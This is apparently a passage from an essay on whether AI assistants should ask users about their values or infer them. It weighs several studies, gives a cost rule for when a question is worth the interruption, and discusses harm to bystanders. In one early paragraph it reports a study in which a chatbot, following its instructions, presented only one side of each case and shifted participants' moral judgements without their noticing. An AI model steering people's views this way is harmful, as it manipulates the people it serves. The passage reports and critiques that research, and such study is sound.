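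The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from neutral conversations fell too, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between the groups narrowed. Teng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the persuasion persisted, but they don't report the more direct test, which would compare the two groups' total change over the two weeks.

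The neutral conversations were also about a different subject, so some of the immediate change could come from thinking about a case for five minutes, whatever the chatbot said. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but the evidence is indirect.

The study raises two problems for a program that asks people about their values. The first is that answers can change even when nobody tries to change them, as the high ratings did in the neutral condition. The researchers deliberately chose cases that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale with moderate confidence. Judgements about such cases are probably easier to change than judgements about murder, but a program also has the most reason to ask about doubtful cases.

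The second problem is that the way a question is asked can influence the answer. The chatbot had instructions to bring up motives, pressure and the chance to put things right when it was meant to make people more lenient, and to stress foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences when it was meant to make them stricter. These are all legitimate considerations, so a person who changes her mind after hearing them may be judging better, but the chatbot presented only one side. Alice's phone could do the same by accident. "Your father is calling from the hospital. Should I ring?" and "You are in a meeting with twelve people. Should I ring?" may both accurately describe the same situation, yet she might answer them differently. A fairer question would mention both facts.

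Even a stable answer may be too general to predict what someone will do. Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, which found that general moral values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a context. They also cite older research showing that attitudes predict behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. Their own results fit this pattern. When VISTA's first network was given only people's general beliefs about the world, it predicted 63.2% of their specific opinions, compared with 61.5% when it was given no information about them. These findings are a reason to ask users about sample cases instead of general values, and an equally strong reason not to infer general values and then apply them to particular acts.

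These studies don't show whether asking works better than inferring, because none of them compares the two on the same users and cases. VISTA comes closest. It compares short and long surveys, and different ways of using the same answers, but it doesn't compare predicting a person's answer to a question with asking them that question directly. That comparison would be pointless under its current measure, which treats the person's survey answer as the correct one, so asking would score 100% by definition.

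A fair comparison would need a different standard. For example, researchers could randomly assign calls to a phone that asks or a phone that infers, then have Alice and her colleagues judge each decision that evening, when she knows what the call was about. This would still measure satisfaction more than permissibility, but it would not guarantee that asking scores higher.

### When a question is worth the interruption

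Without such a test, a program can still weigh the cost of a question against the mistakes it may prevent. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the program's best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. In these illustrative cases, one interruption costs 1.

| Call during a meeting | Chance of error | Cost of error | Expected loss | Ask? |
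|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman | 5% | 2 | 0.1 | no |
| Alice's sister, who wants to chat | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | no |
| Alice's father, who is in hospital | 5% | 40 | 2 | yes |

The phone should ask about the father, even though it is much less sure about the sister, because a mistake about him would be much worse. VISTA's stopping rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It compares each question with the first one, so it would stop at the same point whether the profile was for choosing music or handling emergencies.

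The chance of error must be the chance that the chosen act is wrong, which may differ from the chance that the less likely guess is right. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that Alice wants to take a call. Silence causes a loss of 40 if she wants the call, and ringing causes a loss of 4 if she doesn't. The expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 for silence and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for ringing. If the phone can't ask, it should ring, even though there is an 80% chance that this is wrong. If it can ask, it should, because asking causes a loss of only 1.

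The simple rule also assumes that Alice's answer is always right. If her answer has a chance q of being wrong, because she misunderstands the question or would judge differently an hour later, asking prevents only some of the errors:

(p − q) × L > c

If q is 3%, asking about her father is worth (0.05 − 0.03) × 40 = 0.8, which no longer justifies the interruption. Unreliable answers make asking less useful, but they also make inference less reliable if the program learned from similar answers.

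An answer about general values or a sample case can improve many decisions, so the program should add up the benefits across those decisions. Suppose that asking Alice once about family calls would reduce the chance of error from 30% to 25% for each of the next fifty calls like her sister's. The question would be worth 50 × 0.05 × 2 = 5, well above the burden of asking, even though it isn't worth asking about any of those calls individually. It therefore makes sense to ask general questions when small decisions come up often, and to ask about the act at hand when a decision is rare and the stakes are high.

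The hardest number to obtain is p. A program that assigns high confidence to a wrong guess won't ask the user. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program could easily be overconfident in this way, because it matched the Shanghai drivers' routes perfectly with the wrong weights. VISTA estimates its uncertainty and uses the estimate to choose questions, but it steers the language model with its single best guess about the person, as if that guess were certain. Xu and colleagues suggest that a later version could steer less strongly, or ask more questions, when it is unsure about a user.

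Some decisions leave no time to ask the user. A self-driving car can't ask its passenger whether to cross the centre line as a lorry approaches, so it has to rely on earlier answers about sample cases and on rules set in advance.

### Other people's answers

The harm counted for an error should also include harm to other people, which the user's answer may not reduce. If Frank tells Gimli with complete certainty that he wants to share his location in Times Square, Gimli no longer risks misjudging Frank. But if there is a 60% chance that Harold objects, and exposing him against his wishes would do him 20 units of harm, the expected harm to Harold is 12 both before and after Frank answers.

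Gimli could ask Frank whether his uncle Harold would mind. Frank probably has a good idea, so his answer is useful evidence, but it isn't Harold's permission, and Frank has an interest in believing that Harold won't object. Asking Harold directly would be better, and with only one companion present it would be little trouble. In a crowded room, Gimli could have to interrupt a dozen people to decide how to handle one phone call.

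Users can avoid some of these questions by agreeing on a norm in advance. Suppose Alice's colleagues agree at the start of a meeting, before anyone knows whose phone will ring, that phones may ring only for emergencies. A phone can then apply that rule to every call without interrupting them to ask. This works only for people who had a say in the norm, and it doesn't settle whether a particular call is an emergency.

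Donati and colleagues place a different limit on what a user's answers can decide. Their profiles are meant to cover "soft ethics", the choices that remain after a person has complied with the law and accepted rules. The user would then choose among permissible acts but not determine which acts are permissible. The scenario about stealing fruit doesn't fit this limit well, because complying with the law should already rule out the theft. The limit would also prevent a profile from justifying any exception to a rule, including the one for the ambulance.

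Users can still supply facts that help determine whether an exception is justified. For example, Alice's phone could ask her whether her father is about to go into surgery. If he is, her colleagues also have a reason to accept the noise, whereas knowing how much she wants to talk to him mainly helps the phone serve her.
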